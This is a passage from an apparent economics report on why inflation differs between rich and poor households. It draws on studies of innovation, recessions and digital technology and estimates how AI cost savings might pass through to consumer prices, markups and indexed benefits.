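The method would give misleading results if the growing groups bought products that were unusually easy or hard to improve. For example, the number of older people grew quickly, and they may be slower to try new things. Jaravel therefore compared products using only population changes within age groups, or within education groups, and controlled for product type and price level. The estimates for existing products stayed between about 0.23 and 0.42 and were still statistically significant, so the direction of the effect looks secure, though its size is less certain.

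Jaravel also used differences between states to separate the effect of a market's size from the effect of its growth. Inflation was lower in faster-growing markets, but not in larger ones. The gains from innovation therefore go to the group whose spending is rising fastest, rather than to the middle class, which does most of the spending. In the United States in those years, spending rose fastest among high-income households.

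Jaravel checked the role of markups using one grocery chain's records of the prices 250 stores paid and charged. Changes in the stores' markups explained about 58% of the link between low inflation and rich customers. He also estimated manufacturers' markups from their market shares, since a firm with fewer competitors can charge more above cost. Falling manufacturer markups explained 58% of the price response if firms compete on price, and all of it if they compete on quantity.

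Much of the gain to shoppers is therefore profit lost by sellers. Richer households own most company shares, so lower profits probably offset part of what they gained as a group from lower prices.

Finally, Jaravel calculated how much of the gap this mechanism could produce. He worked out how the actual changes in the income distribution shifted demand between products, then applied his estimates. The predicted gap is 0.34 points a year, about half of the 0.66 he observed. The calculation excludes everything else that moved prices in those years.

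### Whether innovations reach everyone in time

An older, more optimistic tradition in economics, the "product cycle" view, holds that rich people buy new products first and pay for their development, and mass production then makes them affordable for everyone. Joseph Schumpeter's example was silk stockings, which capitalism made affordable for factory girls as well as queens, and cars followed the same path.

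Jaravel does not deny that this product cycle happens, but he argues that it cannot work between markets whose customers never overlap. For example, people who drink expensive Scotch and people who smoke gain nothing from new products in each other's markets. He found little sign of the product cycle in packaged goods, but says that cars and consumer electronics could be very different.

The spinach prices fit both accounts. In 2004 organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach, but by 2015 it cost only slightly more and almost anyone could buy it. Poorer households that switched to organic benefited, while those that kept buying ordinary spinach gained nothing from the falling premium. Price indices for each income group capture the second outcome much better than the first, which is the problem Oberfield's model describes.

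When a technology spreads quickly, how long poorer households wait to use it matters as much as the final outcome. A household that starts buying an AI-assisted service fifteen years after its richer neighbours misses fifteen years of the benefit.

### What would have to hold for AI to repeat the pattern

Jaravel studied how demand leads to innovation. AI could also lower the cost of existing products directly, regardless of demand. His mechanism would add to that effect only if several conditions held at once.

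For new products to lower inflation more for richer households, their spending would have to grow faster than that of poorer households. That is likely if AI mainly raises profits and the pay of high earners. If it instead raised the wages of low earners, firms would have a reason to launch more products for poorer customers, which would lower inflation for them.

Firms would also have to concentrate their new products on the growing markets. AI may weaken this tendency by cutting the cost of designing, testing and advertising a product. Only a fast-growing market can repay an expensive launch, so lower costs would let firms also enter markets that hardly grow, such as budget groceries. Jaravel's data end in 2015, so they cannot show which effect would be stronger.

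New sellers would have to be able to enter and compete. If every seller had to rent the same few AI models, or new sellers lacked the largest firms' data, new products might appear without putting much pressure on markups. Buyers would then lose most of the gain, because more than half of the price effect Jaravel measured came from falling markups.

Finally, rich and poor households would have to keep buying different products. Organic and ordinary spinach are separate products, but students and executives use the same general-purpose chatbot, so competition for executives also lowers the price for students. A tool built for family trusts or private clinics would be closer to a separate product for the rich.

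If all this held, the effect would be modest in any one year. If rising incomes at the top made demand for premium products grow one percentage point a year faster than demand for basic ones, Jaravel's estimate implies that premium prices would rise about 0.42 points a year more slowly than basic ones. The gap in inflation between rich and poor households would be smaller, because most households buy some of each. The estimate is also based on population trends that firms could predict years ahead, and prices might respond more slowly or less consistently to a sudden change in incomes.

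### When the gap narrows or reverses

The gap has varied widely from year to year and has sometimes reversed. In the BLS indices, twelve-month inflation in August 2008, just after oil prices peaked, was 1.38 percentage points higher for the bottom quintile than for the top. In February 2016, when oil was at its cheapest in more than a decade, it was 0.31 points lower for the bottom quintile.

Middle-income households had the highest inflation during the surge after the pandemic. Jaravel's indices show that prices rose by 13% at the bottom of the income distribution, about 14.5% in the middle and 14% at the top between May 2020 and May 2022. Petrol and vehicles caused the whole difference, because middle-income households spend a larger share of their budgets on driving. Rural households, who drive more, had cumulative inflation 2.5 percentage points higher than urban ones.

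The pattern changed again as inflation came down. Luduvice and colleagues found that the bottom 40% of households had higher inflation than average from mid-2022 until early 2024. But their wages also grew faster than other people's, and by the end of 2024 they had gained slightly more purchasing power since 2019 than the top 20%.

Chen and colleagues followed 19,030 households in Britain from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2023. They ranked the products in each of 238 grocery categories, such as colas, by price after adjusting for pack size. Prices of the cheapest products rose by about a third, and those of the most expensive by about a fifth. Average inflation on these goods was about 26%. The tenth of households that spend least faced inflation 7.5 percentage points higher than the tenth that spend most. The gap between the bottom and top tenths by income was 4.4 points.

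Almost all of this gap in inflation came from which products people chose within a category. As their budgets shrank, many households had little choice but to switch to cheaper products, which exposed them to more inflation because those products' prices were rising fastest.

In four earlier periods of the same length, between 2012 and 2020, cheap and expensive products in Britain had similar inflation. In the United States, by contrast, Jaravel found that inflation was steadily lower for more expensive products from 2004 to 2015. This difference may partly reflect the two countries' different supermarkets and income trends. Whatever the cause, premium products do not necessarily become relatively cheaper over the long run in every rich country.

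Recessions are a more regular influence. *Non-homothetic Demand Shifts and Inflation Inequality* (Orchard, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, sorts 148 categories of spending, excluding housing, into necessities and luxuries. From 1960 to 2024, prices rose by 4.1% a year for necessities and 2.9% for luxuries. The difference averaged about 2 percentage points in recessions and about 1 point at other times.

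Orchard argues that people whose budgets shrink cut back on luxuries first. The share of spending that went to necessities rose in every American recession after 1959. Makers of necessities must then expand relative to other firms, and their costs rise because they have to draw in workers and equipment better suited to other work. This raises the relative price of necessities, which affects poorer households most.

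Orchard studied surprise changes in monetary policy to separate this effect from the other effects of a recession. A typical surprise tightening lowered real consumer spending by about 0.2% and raised the price of necessities relative to luxuries by about 0.25%. Oil shocks also raised the relative price of necessities, partly because oil makes up about 12% of production costs for necessities and 3% for luxuries. But about half of that rise came from the fall in spending that higher oil prices caused.

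In a model built on these estimates, inflation over the Great Recession of 2007–2009 was nearly 4 percentage points higher for low-income than for high-income households, relative to the earlier trend. The shift in demand contributed 1.8 points, oil prices contributed 0.7 and other factors accounted for the rest. In the 2020 recession, the shift in demand again added nearly 2 points, but other factors and a collapse in oil prices outweighed it, so inflation fell for low-income households relative to high-income ones.

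Orchard found that a shift of demand towards necessities raises their relative price, whereas Jaravel found that faster growth of demand lowers prices. The most likely explanation is that the two effects occur over different periods. Within a year or two, firms can expand only by paying more for workers and materials, while over a decade new firms can enter and push markups down. Both mechanisms could hurt poorer households if AI displaced many workers at once. Total spending would fall, necessities would become more expensive relative to other goods for a while, and firms would develop new products for households whose incomes were still growing.

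In Orchard's data, labour accounts for about 59% of the cost of producing luxuries and 45% for necessities. If a technology cut labour costs by 10% in every industry, and firms passed on the whole saving, luxuries would become about 5.9% cheaper and necessities about 4.5%. However, these shares count all wages equally, even though AI can do much more of the work in a law firm than in a restaurant.

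### Benefits that follow the average price

Governments raise many benefits each year in line with a price index so that inflation does not erode them. This works well for people whose own prices follow the average. For others, the gap between their own inflation and the index affects the real value of their benefits as well as how accurately economists measure their living standards.

The government raises the poverty line with the official CPI, although prices have risen faster for people near the line. Jaravel recalculated the line from 2002 onwards with an index for households just below it. By the end of 2023, 2.3 million people were below the recalculated line but above the official one. Some programmes for poor households, such as Medicaid, use the poverty line to decide who qualifies, so the choice of index affects who gets help. In 2021 a working group of federal agencies recommended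 that BLS produce an index for low-income households for this purpose. BLS describes its current indices by income as research series that may contain larger errors than the official ones.

The same reasoning applies to pensions. Social Security retirement benefits cost about $1 trillion in 2023. Jaravel estimates that raising them since 2002 in line with the prices that people over 65 face would have added about $50 billion a year. Taxpayers would have to pay for the increase.

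Innovation for richer buyers made organic food relatively cheaper, which held down the food component of the CPI. As a result, food stamps, the federal benefit that helps poor households buy groceries, rose more slowly. Most recipients did not buy organic food, so they did not benefit from its lower prices.

The shortfall compounds. Suppose a family receives $6,000 a year in food benefits, which rise with the average index by 2.5% a year, while the prices it pays rise by 3%. After one year, the benefit is $30 too small to buy the original basket. After ten years, it is about $383 a year too small.

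AI could have the same effect by cutting the price of any product that is covered by the CPI and bought mostly by richer households. The CPI weights households by their spending, so the top quintile counts for about a third of it and the bottom quintile for about a ninth. Suppose AI cuts the price of private tutoring and legal advice by 25%, and these services make up 2% of the average basket but 0.4% of the basket of people who live on benefits. The CPI ends up 0.5% lower than it would have been, so a household with $20,000 a year in indexed benefits receives $100 less. It saves only $20 on tutoring and advice, which leaves it $80 a year worse off than if their price had not fallen. Cheaper investment management would not have this effect, because the CPI leaves out most of what households pay for it.

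## What computers and software did to rich and poor baskets

Computers and software are the closest measured precedent for AI. They spread through American workplaces over half a century, took over some office tasks and sped up others, and changed costs far more in some industries than in others. Arvai and Mann (2026) find in *Consumption Inequality in the Digital Age* that high-income households buy more of the products that depend on this technology, and that these products became cheaper relative to others, so the price changes favoured the rich.

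Kai Arvai (Banque de France) and Katja Mann (Copenhagen Business School) have revised their paper considerably since its first version in 2021, and the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* now lists it as forthcoming. The 2026 abstract states the main findings without figures. The figures here come from the August 2023 version, Arvai and Mann (2023), unless another year is given.

### From office computers to household baskets

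Arvai and Mann first measured each industry's digital intensity, which is the value of its digital assets divided by the value of all its capital apart from buildings. They used data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts and estimates the value of 96 types of asset in each of 61 private industries. In conference slides on the paper, Arvai and Mann (2024) count 16 of these types as digital, including mainframes, PCs, storage devices and software. Average digital intensity rose from almost zero in 1960 to 16% in 2017. Finance, insurance and computer manufacturing had the highest figures, and agriculture, textiles and plastics had some of the lowest.

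An industry also depends on its suppliers' computers. A bakery may own very few, but it buys insurance, transport and flour from firms that own more. Arvai and Mann used the Bureau's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to average a producer's own digital intensity with that of its inputs. They repeated the calculation until the numbers stopped changing, because those inputs have inputs of their own. If the bakery adds half the value of a loaf and has a digital intensity of 6%, while its suppliers average 14%, the loaf's digital intensity is 10%. This step produced a digital intensity for about 400 final products.

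Finally, they matched 809 spending categories in the Consumer Expenditure Surveys to 159 of these products and calculated each income group's average digital intensity, weighted by its budget shares, for every year from 1996 to 2017. The sample covers only households whose head was aged 16 to 64, in the labour force and not self-employed, and leaves out the top and bottom 5% by income. Its poorest households are therefore mostly working families, unlike those in the surveys' bottom quintile.

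### Who bought the digital-intensive products

Arvai and Mann (2022) put the digital intensity of the basket in 2011–17 at about 15% for the poorest households and 17% for the richest, which makes the richest households' basket 13% more digital-intensive. Most of the difference is between the poorest 30% of households and everyone else, and digital intensity hardly changes with income above that point. The gap widened slightly after 1996.

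| Category | Share of poorest tenth's spending, 2017 (%) | Share of richest tenth's spending, 2017 (%) | Digital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, drink and tobacco | 14.0 | 7.2 | Low |
| Clothing and textiles | 5.1 | 3.9 | Low |
| Housing | 26.1 | 28.8 | Average |
| Finance and insurance | 5.5 | 7.0 | High |
| Education | 0.5 | 3.1 | High |
| Professional services | 0.3 | 1.0 | High in law and accounting |

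Food matters most for the poorest households, because it takes up twice as large a share of their budgets as it does for rich households, and food producers use few computers. Whether rich or poor households spent the larger share on professional services reversed over the period. Around 1997, these services took 0.8% of spending in the poorest tenth and 0.7% in the richest. Some of that change may be noise, as in other small categories.

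Digital intensity still rises with income when Arvai and Mann exclude finance and insurance, and also when they exclude durable goods, though a little less steeply. Across individual households, digital intensity is about 0.21 percentage points higher for each extra $10,000 of income. The difference falls to 0.11 points once they control for age, education, family and location, so these characteristics account for about half of the link.

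### What happened to prices

Arvai and Mann then compared the digital intensity of 300 products with their average inflation between 1997 and 2017. A straight line fitted to the data has a slope of −4.22, so a product with a digital intensity 10 points higher had, on average, inflation about 0.42 points a year lower. Prices fell most for apps, games, computers and electronics. They rose most for housing and fuel, for reasons that Arvai and Mann say were unrelated to technology.

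Over the same two decades, prices rose by about 6 percentage points more for the poorest households than for the richest. To estimate how much of this gap came from digital technology, they multiplied the slope relating inflation to digital intensity by the difference in digital intensity between the two baskets, which they assumed was 3 percentage points. The result is about 0.13 points of inflation a year, or 2.8% over the whole period. This is the roughly 3% by which the group price indices diverged, and it is almost half of the actual 6-point gap.

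The calculation is sensitive to rounding. At the levels in the 2022 version, a 13% difference between baskets is closer to 2 percentage points than to 3. If the difference is 2 points, the drift would be about 1.9%, or a third of the gap.

In the 2022 version, Arvai and Mann also looked separately at products with a digital intensity above 40%, which took about a tenth of the median household's spending. Inflation on these products was lower for the richest tenth of households than for the poorest tenth in 18 of the 21 years from 1997 to 2017. The richest households got this advantage by changing what they bought. If both groups had kept their 1996–97 baskets, the richest tenth would have had higher inflation on digital products than the poorest tenth in every year from 2007.

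The 2023 version also reports that, to afford its 1997 basket at 2017 prices, the poorest tenth would have needed extra income worth more than 80% of what it earned in 1997, while the richest households would have needed only about 40%. These figures cover inflation from all causes. They are also measured relative to income, and the poorest households spend more than their reported income while the richest spend less. Since the two groups' price indices differed by only about 6 points, dividing by income probably explains most of the gap between 80% and 40%.

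### A model with both channels

Arvai and Mann built a model of the American economy from 1960 to 2017 that includes both the price channel and the income channel, because the effect of computers on wages cannot be measured from price data. The model has two sectors, and the digital one consists of ten industries: computers and electronics, publishing, data processing, securities, insurance, investment funds, law, accounting, computer systems design and company management. Digital assets make up 45% of capital in these industries and 8.3% in the rest. The digital sector produces about 17% of value added but receives only 9% of consumer spending in the 2024 slides, presumably because other firms buy much of its output.

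The model has three kinds of worker. Graduates do professional and managerial work. Other workers choose between routine jobs, such as clerical, sales and factory work, and manual jobs, such as cleaning, driving and repairs. Computers replace routine workers quite easily. When computers become 10% cheaper relative to routine labour, firms use about 22% more of them per routine worker. Graduates and computers are complements, so cheaper computers raise the demand for graduates.

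Arvai and Mann take the fall in the price of computers and software from official statistics and include no other technical change in their model. As digital equipment gets cheaper, costs fall most in the sector that uses it most, so everything else becomes more expensive relative to that sector's output.

How much a household gains from this depends on its budget shares. In the model, the share of spending that goes to the non-digital good is

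share = ν × (P₂ / e)^ρ × (P₁ / P₂)^θ

where e is the household's total spending, P₁ is the price of the non-digital good and P₂ the price of the digital one. The constant ν sets the average share, θ sets the response to relative prices, and ρ sets the response to how rich the household is. If ρ were zero, rich and poor would buy the same mix. Arvai and Mann chose its value, 0.117, partly to reproduce the difference in budget shares between the richest and poorest tenths. At that value, doubling a household's spending cuts the non-digital share by about 8%. A household that used to spend 90% of its budget on non-digital goods would then spend 83%, and its digital share would rise from 10% to 17%.

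The digital good is a luxury because richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on what the ten industries sell, including insurance, investments and legal advice. The firms that sell these rely on office work. The ten industries do not include telecommunications and broadcasting, on which poor households spend a larger share of their budgets than rich ones do.

The table shows the model's results, with each group's 1960 income set to 100. The second column is the income each group would have needed in 2017 to be as well off as in 1960. Only comparisons between groups are meaningful, because the model leaves out general inflation.

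| Group | Income in 2017 | Income needed to offset price changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest tenth | 235 | 185 | 50 |
| Routine workers | 178 | 170 | 8 |
| Graduates | 242 | 155 | 87 |

Incomes more than doubled at the top and the bottom but grew much less in the middle, so a graph of income growth against income is U-shaped. The cost of price changes falls steadily as income rises, so subtracting it lowers the left side of the U far more than the right and produces a J shape. The poorest tenth's incomes grew nearly as much as graduates' incomes, but their living standards rose little more than half as much. People between the 40th and 77th percentiles gained only slightly more than 10%.

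### How much the price channel adds

Estimates of how much the price channel contributes to inequality differ widely between versions of the paper. The 2021 results come from a column that Arvai and Mann published in January 2022.

| Version | Workers in the model | Gain for graduates | Gain for others | Contribution of prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Graduates and everyone else | 22.3% | 5.3% | 22.5% of the rise in consumption inequality |
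| 2022 | Graduates and everyone else | 28.5% | 2% | Rise in inequality 25% larger than from incomes alone |
| 2023 | Graduates, routine and manual workers | 87% | About 50% for the poorest tenth, 10% in the middle | Ratio of rich to poor spending up 15% instead of 3% |

The first two versions nearly agree. A 25% addition to the income effect is a fifth of the total, close to the 22.5% in the 2021 version. The third version uses the ratio of spending at the 90th percentile to spending at the 10th. This ratio rises by 3% in money terms and by 15% after adjusting each group's spending for its own inflation, so prices account for about four-fifths of the 15% increase.

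Most of the change comes from splitting up the workers without degrees. When the model pools them, their pay falls behind that of graduates, and incomes explain most of the growing gap between the two groups, with prices adding about a fifth. When the model separates them, manual workers' pay keeps up with graduates' pay, so incomes barely widen the gap between top and bottom, and prices explain nearly all of a much smaller increase. The contribution of prices therefore depends on which gap is measured.

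The estimated link between digital intensity and inflation also became stronger. In the 2022 version, the slope was −2.4, the difference between baskets was 2 points, and the price indices took 57 years to drift 2.8% apart. In the 2023 version, they took 22 years. Between the two versions, Arvai and Mann replaced their own matching of spending categories to price series with Jaravel's. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the choice of matching can more than double the speed of the drift.

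### Does the evidence show that computers did this?

The main measure is the share of an industry's capital that is digital, which doesn't show how much money computers saved the industry. A law firm owns little besides computers, so it scores highly even if they are a small part of its costs. The 2024 slides give labour's share of value added as 70% in the digital sector and 50% in the other. Digital capital would then account for very roughly 12% of value added in the digital sector (40% of the remaining 30%) and 4.5% elsewhere (9% of the remaining 50%). The gap between the sectors is still large, but the digital sector's share of value added is less than three times the other's, while its share of capital is more than four times the other's.

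Digital intensity also explains only 1.7% of the variation in inflation between products. In data that end in 2012, it accounts for about 4% of the variation on its own, and adding each product's import share raises this to 21%. The slope for digital intensity shrinks from −6.1 to −5.2 but remains statistically significant. Cheap imports therefore do not account for the link between digital intensity and lower inflation, though they did more than computers to determine which products became cheaper. The regression does not control for rising demand from richer households, which Jaravel found to lower prices and which could have affected the same products.

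The model can't show how much digital technology contributed, because Arvai and Mann assume that it and the growing number of graduates explain all the changes the model is fitted to. The model reproduces the inflation gap between rich and poor almost perfectly without being tuned to do so, but their regression attributes less than half of that gap to digital intensity. If the regression is closer to the truth, the model makes the price channel about twice as strong as it was, and the J should look more like the original U.

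The result disappears under another definition of "digital". The Bureau of Economic Analysis's digital economy account classifies products by what they are rather than how firms make them, so telecommunications and broadcasting count as digital, while insurance and accounting largely do not. By this measure, richer households have slightly less digital baskets than poorer ones. The production-based definition seems the better guide for AI, since the question is which products become cheaper to make. But households also gain when they buy the technology itself, and the pattern by income is different for those purchases.

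Free digital goods are missing as well, because they have no price and so no budget share. To check whether this biased their results, Arvai and Mann repeated the exercise with the American Time Use Survey, in which people record their activities over a day. They gave each of more than 400 activities the digital intensity of a related product. Richer people's time was slightly more digital-intensive, with a gap of about half a percentage point between the top and bottom tenths, and the poor did not spend systematically more time on activities such as games and email. This suggests that the omission does not hide heavier digital use by the poor, but time spent does not measure how much people value an activity. *The Digital Welfare of Nations* finds relatively larger gains from free digital goods for people with lower incomes.

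Not all studies find that prices widened inequality in these years. Fang, Hannusch and Silos (2025), in *Luxuries, Necessities, and the Allocation of Time*, estimate that rising prices reduced consumption inequality between 2004 and 2019, mainly because leisure luxuries became more expensive. They study activities instead of products and include the value of a household's time in the cost, so a long restaurant meal or a holiday counts for more than it does in spending data. This estimate and the finding that prices widened inequality may both be right, because they measure different things. If so, cheaper digital products helped the rich while other luxuries became more expensive for them.

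### What may carry over to AI

AI will plausibly cut costs first in the industries of the digital sector. Finance, insurance, law, accounting and software consist mainly of work with text, numbers and code, and in the 2024 slides 79% of the digital sector's employment is cognitive, against 59% in the other sector. Education is also among the most digital-intensive products. Richer households still spend a larger share of their budgets on all of these, so AI-driven price declines would initially favour them, as earlier declines did.

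AI's effect could also be stronger than that of computers, because AI does some of the work itself. Computers entered these industries as equipment, which makes up a much smaller share of their costs than labour does. Suppose that AI cuts labour costs by 30% in the digital sector and by 10% elsewhere, that firms pass on the whole saving, and that nothing else changes. With the labour shares above, prices would fall by 21% in the digital sector and 5% elsewhere. A poor household that spends 7.5% of its budget on the digital sector would save 6.2% of its total spending, and a rich one that spends 10.5% would save 6.7%. The gap is only about half a percentage point, despite the very uneven price falls, because both households spend around nine-tenths of their money outside the digital sector.

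The precedent looks less reliable for incomes. Computers replaced clerks and made graduates more productive, which raised the right side of the J. AI can draft contracts, write software and analyse accounts, so it may compete with graduates directly. High earners could then gain most from lower prices while falling behind in pay, which did not happen on any scale in the computer era. AI may also reach services that computers changed little, such as medical diagnosis. The baskets of older and poorer households would then matter more than they do in a sample of working-age families.

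Arvai and Mann can measure digital capital because firms mostly own their computers, but firms often rent AI, by subscription or by the amount they use. The AI then appears in the accounts as a purchased service, and a firm's own digital intensity may not change. Input-output tables would capture some of this AI through the suppliers' data centres, but repeating the study with the same method would probably understate how much AI goes into a product.

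Finally, AI has so far come with higher technology prices for consumers, whereas in the computer era falling equipment prices drove the whole process. Hoenig (2026), in *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns*, reports that consumer prices for computer software and accessories rose by a record 17% in the year to June 2026, as spending on AI infrastructure raised demand for technology products. Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, built an index of AI activity from patents, investment and data centres, and estimates that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American inflation between 2007 and 2025, with the effect growing in recent years. Both cover a period when firms are building and buying the equipment, and costs in the industries that use AI could still fall later. Until costs fall, households pay more for some digital products without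 the savings that offset this in Arvai and Mann's data.

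## How an AI cost saving reaches, or fails to reach, consumer prices

AI may fail to make a product cheaper because producing it involves little work that AI can do, or because the seller keeps the saving.

### The chain for one product

For a single product, the steps multiply:

cost cut = (labour's share of cost × share of the work AI can do × saving per task) + savings passed on by suppliers

price cut = cost cut × pass-through

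Suppose wages make up 60% of an accounting firm's costs. AI can do tasks that account for 40% of those wages, and it makes those tasks 30% cheaper. The firm's costs fall by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 7.2%. If the firm passes on half of the saving, its price falls by 3.6%.

Suppose another 20% of the firm's costs goes on software and outsourced services, and these become 5% cheaper. That adds one percentage point to the saving, so costs fall by 8.2% and the price by 4.1%. When the saving is made earlier in the supply chain, each firm along the way decides how much of it to pass on. If three firms in a row each pass on half, only an eighth of the first firm's saving reaches the household.

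The example assumes that price equals cost, with a normal profit counted as a cost. A firm that charges $100 for something that costs it $80 would save $5.76, and passing on half of that would cut its price by only 2.9%.

The saving per task has the most evidence behind it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reviews studies of writing, customer support, software development, accounting, law and translation, in which AI cut the time a task took by between 15% and more than 50%. In the accounting example, that range would put the cost saving between 3.6% and 12%. But a firm with salaried staff spends less per client only if it uses the time saved to take on more clients or employ fewer people, and it also has to pay for the AI and for someone to check the output.

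### From one product to the whole economy

Economists call this a task-based approach, because it treats every job as a set of tasks and is used to identify which of them a machine can do more cheaply. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used it to estimate that AI would profitably take over about 4.6% of all work within ten years and cut the labour cost of that work by about 27%. Labour is a little over half of the cost of those tasks, so total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) would rise by no more than 0.66% over the decade. If wages, other input prices and profit margins stayed the same, prices would be about 0.66% lower, which is worth roughly $500 a year to the average American household.

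Later estimates are much higher than Acemoglu's. In a 2026 speech, Philip Lane of the European Central Bank cited a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or about 7% over a decade, and an estimate of 0.29 points a year for the euro area. Acemoglu's figure looks too low because his share of tasks reflects what AI models could do in 2023, and they can do far more now. His multiplication is still sound as a first approximation.

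It is the same kind of approximation as the first-order rule for households and, like that rule, is less accurate for large changes. It also doesn't show which prices fall. Finding that out requires a model with separate industries that buy from one another. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues built one in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024). They ranked industries by their exposure to AI and modelled AI as a permanent rise in productivity that differs between industries.

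In this model, an industry's initial exposure has little to do with how much its output grows in the long run, because industries buy from and sell to each other. This favours poorer households, since part of the saving can reach goods, such as food, that look untouched by AI. The same rise in total productivity from AI increases output twice as much if it happens in industries that make consumption goods as in industries that make investment goods.

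In the model, AI's effect on inflation depends on whether people expect the productivity gains. If the gains come as a surprise, inflation falls at first. If people expect them, inflation rises immediately, presumably because households and firms start spending the gains before industries can produce more. AI has had more advance publicity than most technologies, so an early rise in prices would not rule out a later fall.

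### Is the labour in rich baskets the kind AI replaces?

Joachim Hubmer (2023) found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Like Orchard's cost shares, this suggests that AI would favour the rich, but both count all labour alike.

Highfill and Samuels (2026) used a Census survey to identify the American industries that use AI most intensively. Their Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, shows how the type of labour differs between industries.

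| Share of the value of output before 2022 (%) | AI-intensive industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| All labour | 35.8 | 31.0 |
| Workers with a degree | 26.4 | 12.0 |
| Workers without a degree | 9.4 | 19.0 |
| Services bought from other firms | 31.3 | 23.8 |

AI-intensive industries and other industries spend similar amounts on labour, but the AI-intensive ones spend more than twice as much on graduates. If AI can do 40% of graduates' work and 10% of other workers' work, and makes that work 30% cheaper, costs fall by 3.4% in the AI-intensive industries and 2.0% in the others, before counting savings at their suppliers. If AI could instead do a quarter of everyone's work, costs would fall by 2.7% and 2.3%.

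Hubmer's finding that rich households' spending is more labour-intensive probably overstates how far AI favours them. AI's effect on a household's prices depends on how much graduate desk work goes into what it buys, and much of the extra labour in what rich households buy is cooking, cleaning and caring.

The prices of those hands-on services could still change through wages. When productivity rises in only some industries, the others usually have to raise pay to keep their staff, so their prices go up. This is known as Baumol's cost disease. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) argues that AI may work differently, because it can push workers out of the industries that adopt it. Those workers look for jobs elsewhere, which lowers wages there. Cleaning and childcare would then get cheaper, but the people who do this work would earn less. If the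 gains from AI instead raised domestic incomes, demand for such services would grow and their prices could rise.

### Who keeps the saving

In a market with many sellers and easy entry, competition lowers prices by the full cost saving. A monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve passes on half. Of a seller's costs, only the cost of serving one more customer affects its best price. If AI makes it cheaper to design a product or run a head office, that price doesn't change, and the saving becomes profit until it attracts new competitors.

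Some evidence suggests that new competitors are arriving. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), which covers every firm registered in China between 2021 and 2024, finds that generative AI made it easier for small firms to start. Evidence on existing American firms is less encouraging for buyers. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, measured AI use by the share of job adverts that list AI skills. Where this share grew one standard deviation more than average, markups rose about 5% more between 2010 and 2018 and about 4% more between 2019 and 2025.

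The link between AI and market concentration, by contrast, was strong in the first period and vanished in the second. A possible explanation from their model is that adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt first and gain market share, but smaller adopters start to win customers back once about 15% of firms use it. Adoption in the United States is now around 18%, so concentration should fall from here. But if AI spreads because it gets cheaper, the average markup keeps rising, because adopters pass on only part of their cost savings.

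Firooz and colleagues measure markups by comparing sales with the "cost of goods sold", an accounting item that leaves out much overhead. A firm that replaces service staff with software could therefore show a higher markup on this measure without making any more profit.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that large American companies that have built AI deeply into their business are about 6% more profitable than non-adopters, while those at an early stage are 1% to 3% less profitable. Revenue per employee shows no clear link with adoption. This pattern could arise because firms keep their savings, but also because profitable firms can better afford to adopt AI.

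European firms don't expect to cut prices either. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, report a survey of about 6,000 firms in December 2025. Around 70% used AI, but only 7% described their use as significant. These significant users expected to raise their prices over the next year by 0.85 percentage points more than non-users did, and they did not expect lower wage or input costs. They may be recovering what they spent on AI, selling something better, or using a stronger market position. The survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only the last is bad for customers.

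The seller of the AI may also keep most of the saving, leaving the adopting firm little to pass on to consumers. Suppose a task costs $10 in wages, and AI can do it with $1 of computing. If many AI companies compete, their fee falls towards $1 and the firm saves almost $9. A monopolist could charge $9.90, and the firm would still adopt the AI. The task would then use $1 of computing instead of $10 of labour, but the price of the final product would hardly change.

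Athey and Scott Morton model an economy that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist. The supplier can charge for each use, which raises its customers' running costs, and for access, which reduces the number of firms that can afford to enter the market. The highest fee per use depends on what displaced workers could earn elsewhere, since a firm won't pay more for AI than for a worker. If a regulator caps one charge, the supplier raises the other. Displaced workers can lose twice in this model, first when AI lowers their wages and again when a higher AI price keeps the things they buy from getting cheaper.

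The largest AI suppliers are American, so their fees mostly stay in the United States, but the fees go to shareholders, who are mostly well off. Whether suppliers will have this much power is uncertain. Firooz and colleagues point out that a growing number of companies sell small, cheap language models that compete with the large ones.

Law and regulation can also keep a cost saving from reaching consumers. Where only a licensed professional may advise a client or sign a document, AI can prepare the work but a professional still has to review it. If such a rule reduced the share of work AI can do from 40% to 10%, the cost saving in the accounting example would shrink from 7.2% to 1.8%. Licensing also limits the number of sellers. Most American states, for instance, do not let non-lawyers own law firms, which keeps out software companies that might sell legal work cheaply. Regulators approve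 many electricity and insurance prices in advance, so a saving may not lower those prices until the next review. In health care, an insurer or government often pays the bill, so patients may not receive the saving directly.

Differences in pass-through can change whether rich or poor households gain more. Suppose a poor household spends 15% of its budget on groceries and 0.5% on professional services, while a rich one spends 8% and 3%. AI cuts the cost of groceries by 2% and of professional services by 7.2%. If sellers pass on the full saving, the rich household gains 0.38% of its spending and the poor one 0.34%. If supermarkets pass on all of their saving but professional firms only a quarter, the rich household gains 0.21% and the poor one 0.31%. Price changes then favour the poor household, but only because the professional firms keep most of their saving, and their owners are likely to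 be rich.

### Prices set by algorithm

Firms also use AI to set prices. *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026) tracks this through job adverts and finds that larger and more productive firms are more likely to adopt AI pricing, and that adopters then grow faster and become more profitable. Related research that Firooz and colleagues cite also finds higher markups, especially at large firms.

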